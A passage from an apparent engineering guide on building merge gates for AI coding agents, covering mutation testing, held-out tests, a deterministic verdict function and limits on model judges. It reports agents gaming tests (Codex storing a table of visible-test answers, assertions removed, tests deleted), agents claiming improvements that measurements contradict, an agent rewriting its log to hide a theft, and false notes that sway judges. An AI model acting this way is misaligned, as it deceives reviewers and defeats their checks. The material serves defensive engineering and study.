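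The people responsible for the code at Google strongly prefer fixes that come with a test that reproduces the bug. Agents don't always supply one, and in the failed attempts that Cheng and colleagues examined, a common reason was that the agent had treated its test as temporary and deleted it before finishing. People often leave tests out too. Only 39% of the fixes that Google's developers wrote in 2024 for one common type of crash included a test change. A gate that requires a reproduction test for every fix is therefore stricter than Google's own practice, and it needs an exception for bugs that are hard to reproduce.

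The check takes little compute, because it adds one build of the old version and a run of only the new tests, but it is narrow. If a pull request adds a new function, every test that calls it fails on the old code because the function doesn't exist there, so even a test without an assertion meets the requirement. The gate should therefore count only assertion failures, though tests of a new function usually produce none on the old code.

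Refactoring reorganises code without changing what it does, so a good test passes on both the old and new versions, and the absence of a failure doesn't show whether the test is good. The same is true of most changes that only make a program faster. For 30 such changes, *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) ran the pull request's tests on both versions and also ran the same operation on each at three workload sizes. A gate for performance work also needs to measure speed.

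Even for a bug fix, a valid result shows only that the test distinguishes the old code from the new. Cheng and colleagues found fixes that fitted the agent's own test so closely that they failed the developer's test. Similarly, for the original free-shipping change, a test with a €60 order fails on the old code, which charges €4.90, and passes on the new code, even if the agent misread the request as "more than €50".

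The gate also has to run the rest of the test suite, because a new test can break an old one. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) gives an example from Catch2, a testing tool for C++. An agent wrote four tests that failed before the fix and passed after it. But adding them changed a summary that an existing test compared with a saved copy, so that test failed.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks whether tests can detect faults, without needing an earlier faulty version of the program. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on every copy. If a test fails, the tests have killed the mutant. If all the tests pass, the mutant survives and points to something the tests don't check.

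**Mutation score** = mutants that the tests killed ÷ all mutants

The rules for creating faults are called mutation operators. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes Google's system, which uses five of them.

| Operator | Original code | What the tool may put in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | `a + b` | `a`, `b`, `a - b`, `a * b`, `a / b` or `a % b` (the remainder) |
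| Logical | `a and b` | `a`, `b`, `a or b`, always true, always false |
| Comparison | `a > b` | `a < b`, `a <= b`, `a >= b`, always true, always false |
| Unary | `a` | `a` plus or minus one, or the opposite of a true-or-false value |
| Statement removal | Any statement | Nothing |

Suppose the shop adds €10 to the shipping charge for parcels over 20 kg:

```
1  def shipping(total, weight):
2      charge = 4.90
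3      if total >= 50:
4          charge = 0
5      if weight > 20:
6          charge = 10 + charge
7      return charge
```

The agent tests the function with a light €20 order and a heavy €60 order:

```
def test_shipping():
    for total, weight in [(20, 5), (60, 25)]:
        charge = shipping(total, weight)
        assert charge is not None
```

These two orders run every line and take every branch. The arithmetic, comparison and statement-removal operators produce 20 mutants of this function: five for each comparison, six for the addition, and one for each deletion of line 2, 4, 6 or 7.

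The test kills 4 of the 20 mutants, a score of 20%. Without line 2, the €20 order has no charge to return and the program crashes. Without line 7, the function returns nothing, which the assertion detects. The other two killed mutants replace the addition with a division or a remainder, so the heavy €60 order makes the program divide by zero. The test passes on the remaining 16 mutants, even though each returns wrong charges for the tested orders or would do so for other orders.

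The assertion that raises the score is one that compares the charge with the right amount:

```
def test_shipping():
    assert shipping(20, 5) == 4.90
    assert shipping(60, 25) == 10
```

The orders and the coverage are the same as before, but the test now kills 16 of the 20 mutants (80%). The four surviving mutants show which orders are missing from the test. Two have `total > 50` or `weight >= 20`, so they differ from the original only when the total is exactly €50 or the weight is exactly 20 kg. The other two set the charge on line 6 to `10` or `10 - charge`, which makes no difference when shipping is otherwise free. Adding a €50 order weighing 20 kg, which should ship free, kills the first two, and adding a €20 order weighing 25 kg, which should cost €14.90 to ship, kills the others.

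| Mutants | Number | Killed by `is not None` | Killed by exact charges | Killed with two more orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to `total >= 50` | 5 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Changes to `weight > 20` | 5 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Changes to `10 + charge` | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Deleted statements | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 4 | 16 | 20 |

Real test suites have the same gaps. In the dashboard project from *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, 13 mutants survived in a file with 100% statement coverage and no unit tests of its own.

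Mutants can also reveal that an agent has weakened an old test. *MuMuTestUp* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic test updater that had to repair a test with an outdated expected value. It kept the function call but removed the comparison, and the test passed. The paper's own tool, which uses surviving mutants to decide which assertions are missing, updated the expected value instead.

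### Mutants that no test can kill

Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can tell the two apart. Petrović and colleagues give the example of changing a check that a collection's size equals zero into a check that it is at most zero. The two checks always agree because a size is never negative. Such equivalent mutants lower the score of even a perfect test suite, and no program can identify all of them.

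Other mutants can be killed, but the tests that would kill them aren't worth writing. For example, a tool might change how much memory a list initially reserves. A test could check that number, but it would then fail whenever someone made a harmless adjustment. When Google first showed mutants to its developers, they judged 85% of them unhelpful.

A gate that required a mutation score of 100% would block sound work and push agents to write brittle tests. Google doesn't calculate a score for its projects. It shows a few surviving mutants to the author and reviewers as comments on the change, and a reviewer can require the author to address one. That seems the better model for a merge gate too. A team that wants an automatic block could reserve it for extreme cases, such as a new function in which every mutant survives.

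Mutation testing also doesn't check whether the program does what its owner wanted. If the agent misread the request and wrote `total > 50`, one of the mutants is `total >= 50`, which is the correct code. The agent's tests don't include a €50 order, so this mutant survives. If the gate requires the agent to kill it, the agent may add a test that expects a €50 order to cost €4.90. The mutation score rises, but correcting the code would now make that test fail. A list of surviving mutants is therefore most useful when someone who knows the requirement also sees it.

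### Cost and usefulness at Google and Meta

Mutation testing is slow because each mutant needs its own test run. Suppose the tests for one line take three seconds. With one mutant per line, testing takes about 10 minutes for the earlier 200-line change and 8.5 hours for the whole 10,200-line program. The dashboard developer found mutation testing too demanding to run continuously and started it by hand.

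Google limits the computation needed by creating mutants only in changed lines that the tests run. Mutants in lines the tests don't run would survive anyway, and the coverage report already lists those lines. The system makes at most one mutant per line and runs only the tests that reach it. It also skips code such as logging statements and time limits, where developers rarely want tests. Skipping such code, with refinements based on developers' feedback, raised the share of useful mutants from 15% to 89%. Across 776,740 changes, the tests failed to kill 12.5% of nearly 17 million mutants.

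*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) examines whether surviving mutants point to real bugs, using 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's developers had fixed. The researchers created mutants in the lines that each fix affected. For 1,043 of the bugs (70%), at least one mutant survived the tests that existed before the fix but was caught by the tests added with it. The old tests already ran the faulty code, so measuring coverage would not have revealed the gap. Mutation testing would have given a warning for most of the bugs, though the study can't show that a developer who saw the mutant would have noticed the bug.

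For the other 30% of bugs, no mutant gave such a warning. In a sample of 50 of these bugs, 23 had no obvious mutation operator that could have produced such a mutant. Some involved subtle configuration changes, and others were faults in the specification.

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system Meta uses to generate tests from mutants. A language model introduces privacy faults that no existing test detects, then writes tests that detect them. ACH produced 571 tests from 10,795 classes. Engineers reviewed 191 of its tests and accepted 73%. Nearly half of the 571 tests (277) didn't run any new lines, so a gate that accepted tests only for added coverage would have rejected them.

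Language models seem to create more equivalent mutants than fixed rules do. In a sample of 381 model-written mutants, Foster and colleagues judged 36% to be equivalent, compared with a typical 10% to 15% for rule-based tools. Many differed from the original only in a comment about a supposed bug. After the researchers removed the comments and discarded identical copies, their detector found 96% of the equivalent mutants, and 95% of those it flagged were equivalent. ACH's reviewers never have to deal with equivalent mutants because they see only tests that have killed a mutant.

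*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta also uses mutants to look for bugs in a change before it merges. A language model infers what the change is meant to do and how it could go wrong, then creates mutants of the old code with those faults. It then writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the mutants. If such a test also fails on the real change, the change may have broken something. The method is therefore useful for refactoring, where the new code should behave like the old.

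Most of these alarms were false. Of the 41 that the team took to engineers, 8 were real bugs, 4 of which would have caused serious failures. Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm, so the tests are useful as warnings, but a gate that blocked automatically on them would have been wrong about four times out of five. Generating the tests also takes a lot of computing power, so Meta runs the system overnight on spare computers and only for changes it considers risky.

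Agents can use surviving mutants to improve their tests. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write tests for five Python modules in a single attempt. The tests killed between 24% and 84% of the mutants that counted. Otterson then gave the surviving mutants to either Sonnet or GPT-5.6-terra and asked for tests to kill them. This raised the rates to between 77% and 100% and cost about a dollar or less per module in model fees.

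Those runs started from different sets of tests, so part of the improvement could have been luck. In a second experiment, Otterson kept the starting tests the same, and Sonnet's new tests killed an average of 78% of the surviving mutants. The experiment covered only four modules, two of them from Otterson's own projects. Every new test had to pass on the existing code, so this loop can't correct a misread requirement either.

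### Held-out tests

Held-out tests check the program without relying on anything the agent wrote to test it. Of the three methods, only this one can catch a misread requirement, and only if the tests' author read the requirement correctly. The person who set the task is a good choice of author. A tester or a different model can also write the tests from the original description, preferably before seeing the agent's code. The shop's tests should include an order of exactly €50, because the description mentions that amount.

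The tests should be in a repository that the agent can't read, and only the gate should run them. The agent also shouldn't have access to old commits, build logs or saved test reports, because these can contain copies of the tests. The main drawback is the time it takes to write the tests and update them when the requirements change.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much visible tests can miss. It gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the researchers' own solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agents could see the full description and tests that checked each feature separately. The held-out tests combined those features, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping results one at a time, while a held-out test did both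 in one query.

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but on long tasks the held-out pass rates were much lower. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between the two rates. The largest gap was 21 percentage points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so the best models of late 2026, which are stronger than those in the study, would probably do better.

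The most extreme cheat came from Codex, which had to build a compiler, a program that turns C code into a form the computer can run. Codex used an existing compiler to get the correct output for each visible test, then stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program recognised the visible tests and looked up their answers, so it passed 97% of them and none of the held-out tests.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the run chose the table because it passed more of the visible tests. A team that runs several agents on a task and keeps the version that passes the most tests could make the same choice.

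Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out test scores reward hacking, but deliberate cheating was rare. More often, the agent had built each feature separately and the parts didn't work together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. A gate has to block both kinds of program, but a low held-out score alone isn't evidence that an agent cheated.

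Held-out tests can also miss faults. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler had passed a well-known suite of over 900 test programs but passed 83.3% of the held-out tests. In nearly all its failures, it accepted an invalid program. The well-known suite contained only valid programs, so nobody had noticed. For the same reason, the shop's held-out tests should include a negative order total.

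### How feedback leaks the held-out tests

If the gate tells the agent that a €50 order should have cost €0 but cost €4.90, the agent may correct the comparison or add a special case for €50. Either way, the test is no longer held out. Even if the gate reports only pass or fail, an agent that can submit repeatedly can learn from which versions pass.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on visible tests, more rounds of editing didn't reliably close the gap, and in several set-ups it grew. In an earlier study, they had agents try to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The gap between success on the visible measure and success in realistic use grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Neither experiment gave agents results from the hidden tests, but an agent that gets detailed hidden-test results after every attempt could work towards those tests in the same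 way.

Some feedback is worth giving, because even a bare notice of failure led to some repairs in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. Showing agents more tests sometimes helps too. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap for one database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points.

A reasonable compromise is to tell the agent only that the held-out tests failed, limit its attempts, and keep some tests for a final run whose result it never sees. If the team has to reveal a test, it can move that test to the visible suite and write a replacement.

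### What independent tests leave undecided

Maintainers may reject a patch even if it passes tests that the agent never saw. Four maintainers of three open-source Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 265 patches by models from 2024 and 2025 without being told who had written them. Every patch had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. The maintainers also reviewed human patches that their projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of those. Even after an adjustment for that strictness, they would have rejected about half of the agents' patches.

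Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which no test of behaviour can detect. The agents had a single attempt and, unlike human developers, no chance to respond to comments, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about what agents can achieve.

The table compares what each kind of evidence can expose in a pull request.

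| Evidence | Untested line | Missing assertion | Special-cased input | Misread requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed-line coverage | Yes | No | No | No |
| New test on old code, then on new code | No | Yes, for the behaviour that a bug fix changes | No | No |
| Mutation testing | Only if the tool also changes lines that no test runs | Yes | No | No |
| Held-out tests | No, though they may find a fault in that line | No, though they may find a fault that the assertion would have caught | Yes, if they use other inputs | Yes, if their author understood the requirement and tests a case where the misreading matters |

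## Computing the verdict, and what a model judge may add

The gate has to combine the results of the test suite, the held-out tests and the coverage measurement into a single verdict on the pull request. The safest way is to use a pure function, which is code whose result depends only on the values passed to it. It reads no files and calls no model, so the same measurements always give the same verdict.

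### The verdict function

```
def verdict(m, floor):
    checks = [
        tests_pass(m.suite),
        tests_pass(m.held_out),
        enough_coverage(m.covered, m.changed, floor),
    ]
    if FAIL in checks:
        return FAIL
    if UNABLE in checks:
        return UNABLE
    return PASS

def tests_pass(run):
    if run.failed > 0:
        return FAIL
    if not run.finished or run.total == 0:
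        return UNABLE
    return PASS

def enough_coverage(covered, changed, floor):
    if covered is None or not changed:
        return UNABLE
    if 100 * covered >= floor * changed:
        return PASS
    return FAIL
```

Here `m` holds the gate's own measurements of the head commit, and `floor` comes from the main branch. The agent's description of its work isn't an input, so it can't change the result. The coverage check multiplies instead of dividing, which avoids rounding.

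In the earlier 200-line change, the tests ran 60 lines and the floor was 80%. The verdict is FAIL because 60 × 100 = 6,000 is less than 80 × 200 = 16,000. If the tests had run 170 lines but the held-out tests had crashed halfway, with no failures before the crash, the verdict would be UNABLE.

*FinVerify* (2026), a system that checks the output of financial agents, ranks its results in the same order. A proven violation outweighs everything else, and an incomplete check outweighs any number of successful ones. It also makes no decision when none of its checks applies. The code above does the same for a pull request that changes no executable lines, so a team that wants documentation changes to merge automatically needs a separate rule for them.

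FAIL and UNABLE both stop the merge, but FAIL means that the agent has to fix its work, while UNABLE usually means that someone has to rerun or repair the gate. The two can be hard to tell apart when, for example, the gate can't read a file, because either the agent or the gate may be at fault. Bhardwaj and colleagues decide by checking whether the agent was allowed to write the file, using a list of protected files that the gate needs anyway. A syntax error in the online shop's product code is therefore a FAIL, and a damaged settings file from the main branch is an UNABLE.

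The build server also has to pass on the third result, UNABLE, correctly. On GitHub, a required check with the result "neutral" doesn't block the merge, even though "neutral" seems like a natural translation of UNABLE.

### Why the function doesn't ask a model

A model judge is a language model that assesses a change or the record of how an agent made it. There are several reasons not to add its assessment to the list of checks, even though doing so would take one line of code. Some of these reasons have better evidence than others.

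The agent that wrote a change is the least suitable judge of it, because it would be assessing its own work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Park and Choi in which an agent attempted improvements over 54 rounds. The agent claimed an improvement every time, so a gate that relied on its verdict accepted all 54 rounds, although 56% of the measured changes were zero or negative. The final result was 19% below the best the agent had reached.

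A separate judge can do better if it sees the right evidence. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), a judge that couldn't see the measured result accepted 40% of the changes that made things worse. On another task, where the judge could compare the work with a specification, it rejected every unproductive change. A judge in a merge gate should therefore get the gate's measurements as well as the code.

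#### Text that sways the judge

A judge also reads text that the agent wrote, such as comments, names and commit messages. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily a false note could change the verdicts of four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. The note said that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. It overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it, depending on the judge and the tasks. In 67% to 75% of these reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge had investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert.

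The note had one of its largest effects when it appeared in the judge's instructions, which an agent normally can't edit. The effect was about half as large when the note appeared in the middle of the agent's log. On four of the five sets of tasks, the judges were also easier to sway toward rejecting sound work than toward accepting faulty work. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, whose bug fixes most resemble ordinary pull requests.

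Weaker hints can also mislead a judge. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked judges to choose the better of two pieces of code and added notes that had no bearing on whether the code worked. A note about qualities such as formatting lowered one GPT-based judge's accuracy on test code from 77.5% to 62.5%. The other two judges were very small models, so their results are weak evidence about current ones.

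The best counterevidence comes from a randomised test in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), which showed judges the agent's own final message for some attempts and withheld it for others. The message didn't make the judges accept more failed patches. An ordinary "all done" is evidently much less persuasive than an expert's supposed approval, though a hostile author wouldn't stick to ordinary messages. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should replace human reviewers, warns that a comment or other text in the code could instruct the reviewing agent to approve it.

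One defence is to withhold the agent's account from the judge. In *StateAct* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer, the final check gets only the task and access to the machine. It has to find the requested result itself, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. This can't fully protect a judge of code, which still has to read the agent's comments and names in the code.

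Li also found that judges accepted failed patches more often when a more capable agent had written them, even on the same tasks. Hiding the agent's message doesn't solve this problem. A follow-up with eight agent configurations on the same 250 bug reports found a rank correlation of 0.94 between capability and false acceptance. The data are observational, but a likely explanation is that better agents make mistakes that look more like correct code. A team that tested its judge on an older agent can't assume the same error rate for a newer one.

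#### Answers that change between runs

A judge can also give different answers to the same question. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on the same comparisons of chatbot answers, with the model version fixed and the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% overall, but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict ever changed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) likewise found that setting the temperature to zero helped but didn't solve the problem, with GPT-4.1-mini's rate of changed verdicts falling from 13.9% to 7.9%.

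These were matters of preference, and verdicts on clear cases are more stable. When Ghosh had a judge check the same records twice for cheating, the two sets of verdicts agreed almost perfectly. For a gate, the danger is in borderline cases. Suppose a judge accepts a defective change in one run out of five. An agent that can trigger three independent runs then has a 49% chance of at least one acceptance. The gate should therefore run the judge once per head commit, store the verdict and limit how often the agent can resubmit.

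#### Shared blind spots

If the judge is the same model as the author, or a similar one, it may miss the same things. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) explains the statistics. If two reviewers each miss 20% of defects, only 4% get past both when their errors are independent, but 20% do when they miss the same defects. The problem is worse when the reviewer sees only the code, without a statement of what the code was supposed to do. A judge that reads only the shop's `total > 50` can't determine that an order of exactly €50 should ship free.

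*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how much a different model adds as a second reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written 30 pieces of code and documentation, containing 150 planted errors in total. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by another developer's model raised the share to 56.7%. Pairs of reviews by the same model also overlapped more (52%) than pairs by different models (37% to 46%).

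This only weakly supports using a different model. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so that model's ability may explain the gain. Planted errors also differ from a model's own mistakes, which its reviews seem most likely to miss. Song cites a 2025 study of over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, so shared errors may not disappear as models improve.

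#### Verdicts that nobody can recompute

Anyone with the gate's measurements can run the verdict function again and get the same result. With a model judge, an auditor can read the stored answer but can't recompute it, and may not be able to run the same model again. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the platform retired the older one during the study. A team can reduce this problem by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

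Bhardwaj and colleagues, who use no models in their gates, add that the false-accept rate of a model-based gate would apply only to that model on that day. With a fixed function, a team can measure the error rate once and rely on it until someone changes the function or the kind of work it checks.

### What judges catch that rules miss

These objections don't justify ignoring model judges, because judges caught cheats that fixed rules missed in Ghosh's study of cheating on impossible tasks. The table compares detectors on the same 55 cheats and 202 honest passes.

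| Detector | Cheats caught | Honest passes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with the full record | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| Judge with only the agent's final report | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| Judge with the report and a list of changed files | 55 of 55 | 4 of 202 |
| Fixed rules applied to the record | 27 of 55 | 5 of 202 |

The rules checked for signs such as edited test files, network attempts and values copied from a test into the code. They missed special cases that contained no copied value, such as a line that returns zero whenever the input is zero. A judge can recognise such a line as a trick because it also reads the task. Ghosh then scripted 140 increasingly disguised cheats, some of them encoded. The judge caught all of those too and raised no false alarms on 20 harmless decoys.

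Even the judge's five flags on honest passes were for things the agent had actually done. In three runs, it had written its code to fit a faulty test in the original task, and in two it had tried to install a package. The rules' five flags were all for real network attempts.

The comparison leaves out held-out tests, the alternative that matters most for a merge gate. Ghosh did not count Truthgate's held-out tests among the rules because they flag every pass on an impossible task. A gate with equally good held-out tests would have blocked all 55 cheats without a judge. But most teams don't have such complete tests, and a judge can fill some of the gaps.

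The conditions also favoured the judge, because the tasks were single functions, the cheats were plain, and the agents had admitted every one in their final reports. In a later trial of 40 runs, the judge missed a network attempt that appeared only in the operating system's count. In a demonstration with scripted agents, an agent stole a password and then rewrote its own log. A simple keyword-based stand-in for a judge missed the theft, but the signed record still showed it. Ghosh concludes that a judge should read the record, not be replaced by it.

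*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) makes a similar case for judges and a more direct one against held-out tests. The study gave Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI 154 hard programming problems in folders where the agents could read and edit the tests, and held back up to ten tests per problem. Several models then judged the Codex and Claude Code solutions, including 12 that a person confirmed as cheating. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 caught all the cheating and wrongly flagged one solution. Held-out tests added little. They flagged honest solutions that were too slow or missed an edge case, and passed three Claude Code solutions that used a shortcut instead of solving the general problem.

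The first of these supposed errors is an advantage in a merge gate. Gabor and colleagues wanted to detect cheating, so they counted a flag on an honest mistake as a false alarm, but a gate should refuse code that fails on an edge case whatever the author intended. The three shortcuts are a real weakness of the tests, but on sound problems no hard-coded answer passed all the held-out tests. The only cheat that passed them all was an edited test script submitted with a correct solution.

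Twelve cheats are too few to rank the judges. When Gabor and colleagues included problems with faulty tests, GPT-5 missed two of the 12. Contest problems are also easier to judge than large programs, and they note that *ImpossibleBench* found judges much less effective on tasks from real repositories.

Model judges do better on narrow questions. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three judges agreed well with people on specific points, such as whether an agent had read certain files or left its environment intact. They struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that required tracking every action through a long log.

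*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the investigating model must cite a source for each fact. If the claim is exact, ordinary code compares it with the source. Otherwise, a separate model checks it, seeing only the claim and the cited passage. The system rejects any claim whose source it can't find, and treats any requirement still unsettled when its budget runs out as unmet. It caught 97% of deliberately introduced failures and flagged 2% of clean runs. The tasks were office and personal errands, so a team would have to test the method on code, but the design suits a merge gate. For example, a judge that says a test was skipped would have to cite the line in the gate's log.

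### A judge that can only object

The evidence on both sides is consistent with letting a model judge block a change or send it to a person, but never letting it turn a failure into a pass. The gate computes its own verdict first and sends the judge only the changes that passed.

```
def decide(gate_verdict, judge_answer):
    if gate_verdict != PASS:
        return gate_verdict
    if judge_answer != NO_OBJECTION:
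        return ASK_PERSON
    return PASS
```

A missing or garbled answer also goes to a person. In a pilot study, Ayyagari couldn't extract a verdict from about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, and later forced the judges to answer in a fixed format. The gate should store its own verdict separately from the judge's answer, so an auditor can recompute the part that came from measurements.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that this arrangement can't let more defects through. Let α be the false-accept rate, the share of defective changes that pass, and β the false-reject rate, the share of sound changes that don't. If G is the gate and J is any judge, then requiring both to pass gives

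α(G and J) ≤ α(G)  
β(G and J) ≥ β(G)

The proof applies to any fixed collection of changes already labelled defective or sound. A defective change gets through the combination only if both G and J pass it, so the defects that get past both are a subset of those that get past G alone. The number of defective changes is the same in both cases, so the rate can't be higher for the combination. The combination also refuses every sound change that G refuses, and J may refuse more, so β can't be lower.

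The proof holds for any judge, even one that is biased, inconsistent or controlled by whoever wrote the code. An attacker who gets the judge to approve everything removes only the extra protection it adds, and the pull request still has to pass the gate.

Suppose the gate passes 10% of defective changes and rejects 5% of sound ones, while the judge passes 20% and rejects 4%. If their errors are independent and a change needs both approvals, 10% × 20% = 2% of defective changes get through. Both approve 95% × 96% = 91.2% of sound changes, so the false-reject rate is 8.8%. If either approval were enough, more defective changes would get through than with either check alone, and fewer sound ones would be rejected.

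| Rule | False accepts, independent errors | False accepts, possible range | False rejects, independent errors | False rejects, possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and judge must both pass | 2% | 0% to 10% | 8.8% | 5% to 9% |
| Either may pass | 28% | 20% to 30% | 0.2% | 0% to 4% |

The ranges show what can happen when the errors are correlated. If the judge accepts every defect that the gate misses, the false-accept rate stays at 10%. If it accepts half of them, the rate falls to 5%. Correlation can therefore take away the judge's benefit, but as long as both have to pass, adding the judge can't raise the false-accept rate. Letting either one approve a change is worse in every case, because at least the 20% of defects that the judge misses get through. To rule this out, Bhardwaj and colleagues' software only lets gates be combined by requiring all of them to pass.

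Because the judge adds false rejects, its objections should go to a person instead of blocking the change outright. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 pull requests are defective, and the gate passes 10 of these and 855 of the 900 sound ones. If the judge's errors are independent of the gate's, it objects to 8 of the 10 defective changes that passed and about 34 of the sound ones, so a person reads about 42 changes and finds 8 real defects. That seems a good use of a reviewer's time. If the judge missed every defect the gate missed, the person would read about 34 sound changes and find no defects, so a team should track how often the objections are right.

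*FinVerify* treats doubtful evidence similarly. Only a deterministic check can prove a violation there, and an objection from a learned model leads to no decision.

Under this rule, a judge can't pass a pull request that failed because of a flaky test, even if it correctly identifies the cause. Someone has to rerun the test under the gate's normal rules. The theorem also assumes that the rest of the process stays the same. If a team adds a judge and then lowers its coverage floor or stops reading changes because the judge seems to be catching the defects, more defects can get through than before.

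### Which facts the gate may rely on

Some requirements, such as 80% coverage, obviously suit a fixed check, and others, such as readable code, seem to need a judge. For less obvious requirements, a team might ask a model whether a fixed check is enough. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) found that models are unreliable at answering this question in the cases where it matters. Four models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but often disagreed about conditions taken from regulations. On the rules of a working credit agent, they tended to make the same mistake, judging a fixed check to be enough when it wasn't. When all four judged a fixed check to be enough, they were right 97% of the time on the regulations but only 83% of the time on the agent's rules.

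Rhodes's method, COVER, uses the models' agreement only to decide which requirements to try first. A model then writes a check that names the fields it reads and the rule it applies. The check has to do more than repeat the original question, and its result has to change when someone changes a field but not when someone only rewords the record. The fields also have to be attested, meaning the surrounding system produces them and the agent can't write them.

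One of the credit agent's rules said that it must not set `customer_consent_logged` to true without the customer's explicit consent. The agent writes that field itself, so reading it would only show what the agent had claimed, and COVER rejects such a check. A field called `all_tests_passed` in a file from the pull request has the same problem, but the test runner's result from the gate's own run would qualify.

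If a field is missing or the check crashes, COVER sends the requirement to a model judge. A merge gate should send it to a person instead, because otherwise a model's approval could stand in for a check that never ran.

Among the credit agent's 73 rules, COVER wrongly accepted three as suitable for a fixed check, compared with seven when the models' agreement was enough to accept a rule. But COVER replaced only 27% of the judge's work instead of 56%, and its choices were right only slightly more often (85% against 83%). The restriction to attested fields is sound because of what it excludes, but these results don't show that software can sort requirements well. For one merge gate, a maintainer can probably sort them by hand.

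Pieces of admissible evidence may still conflict. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the Java testing tool of the same name, addresses this for checks that a coding agent writes for other agents' work. If comparing the system before and after the work can show whether a requirement was met, that comparison decides, and the log of the agent's messages and actions can't override it. For example, an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking when it hasn't, but the database shows whether the booking still exists. The log counts only for things that leave no trace in the final state, such as whether the agent asked for confirmation first.

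In a merge gate, the state is the head commit and the result of the gate's run on it. If the agent's log shows 225 passing tests but the gate's run shows a failure, the gate bases its verdict on the failure.

Zhang and colleagues also require a check to mark a requirement as unchecked when the available evidence can't settle it, rather than invent a substitute. A gate can do the same by listing next to its verdict what it did not examine, such as whether the new code is easy to maintain. The reviewer or the judge can use this list to decide what to examine.

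On all four benchmarks that run the work, checks written under these rules agreed with the official verdicts better than checks from seven ordinary coding agents. On one of them, agreement beyond chance was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for the best of the seven agents. The rule about state is only one part of the system, so the improvement can't be attributed to that rule alone. When the checks were wrong, they mostly rejected correct work.

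The study also suggests that using a model to write a check before the work exists is safer. A person can read the check, test it and store it where the agent can't edit it, and it then always gives the same result for the same work. Many requirements that sound like matters of opinion can be checked this way. Bhardwaj and colleagues' gate for a runbook, a set of instructions for operating a system, looks for seven required headings with text under each, rather than asking a model whether the document is complete. They admit that such checks can be crude. An earlier version passed a runbook that had all seven headings and nothing under them.

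## Tying the evidence to the revision that is merged

The verdict function assumes that its measurements describe the head commit. If they describe other code, they can lead to a wrong merge even when they are accurate.

Suppose the online shop's gate passes the free-shipping change at 14:00, and ten minutes later the agent pushes another commit that tidies up the function. The gate's result covers only the earlier commit, so the new one is untested. Tests can also run on the wrong branch, as in the earlier case where 225 tests passed on code outside the pull request. A check can also finish too late. If the shop merges the change at 14:12 and the tests pass at 14:20, the shop merged without knowing the result.

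A Git commit's identifier is a hash of its files and history, so any edit produces a new one. To detect a change, the gate has to store the identifier with every result and compare it with the head commit's just before the merge.

### What an evidence record contains

Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, describe how the company MewDesign runs coding agents on its commercial design product. The agents don't rely on each other's summaries. They exchange work through stored records, and each piece of evidence has six fields. For the shop, a record might look like this:

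| Field | Example |
|---|---|
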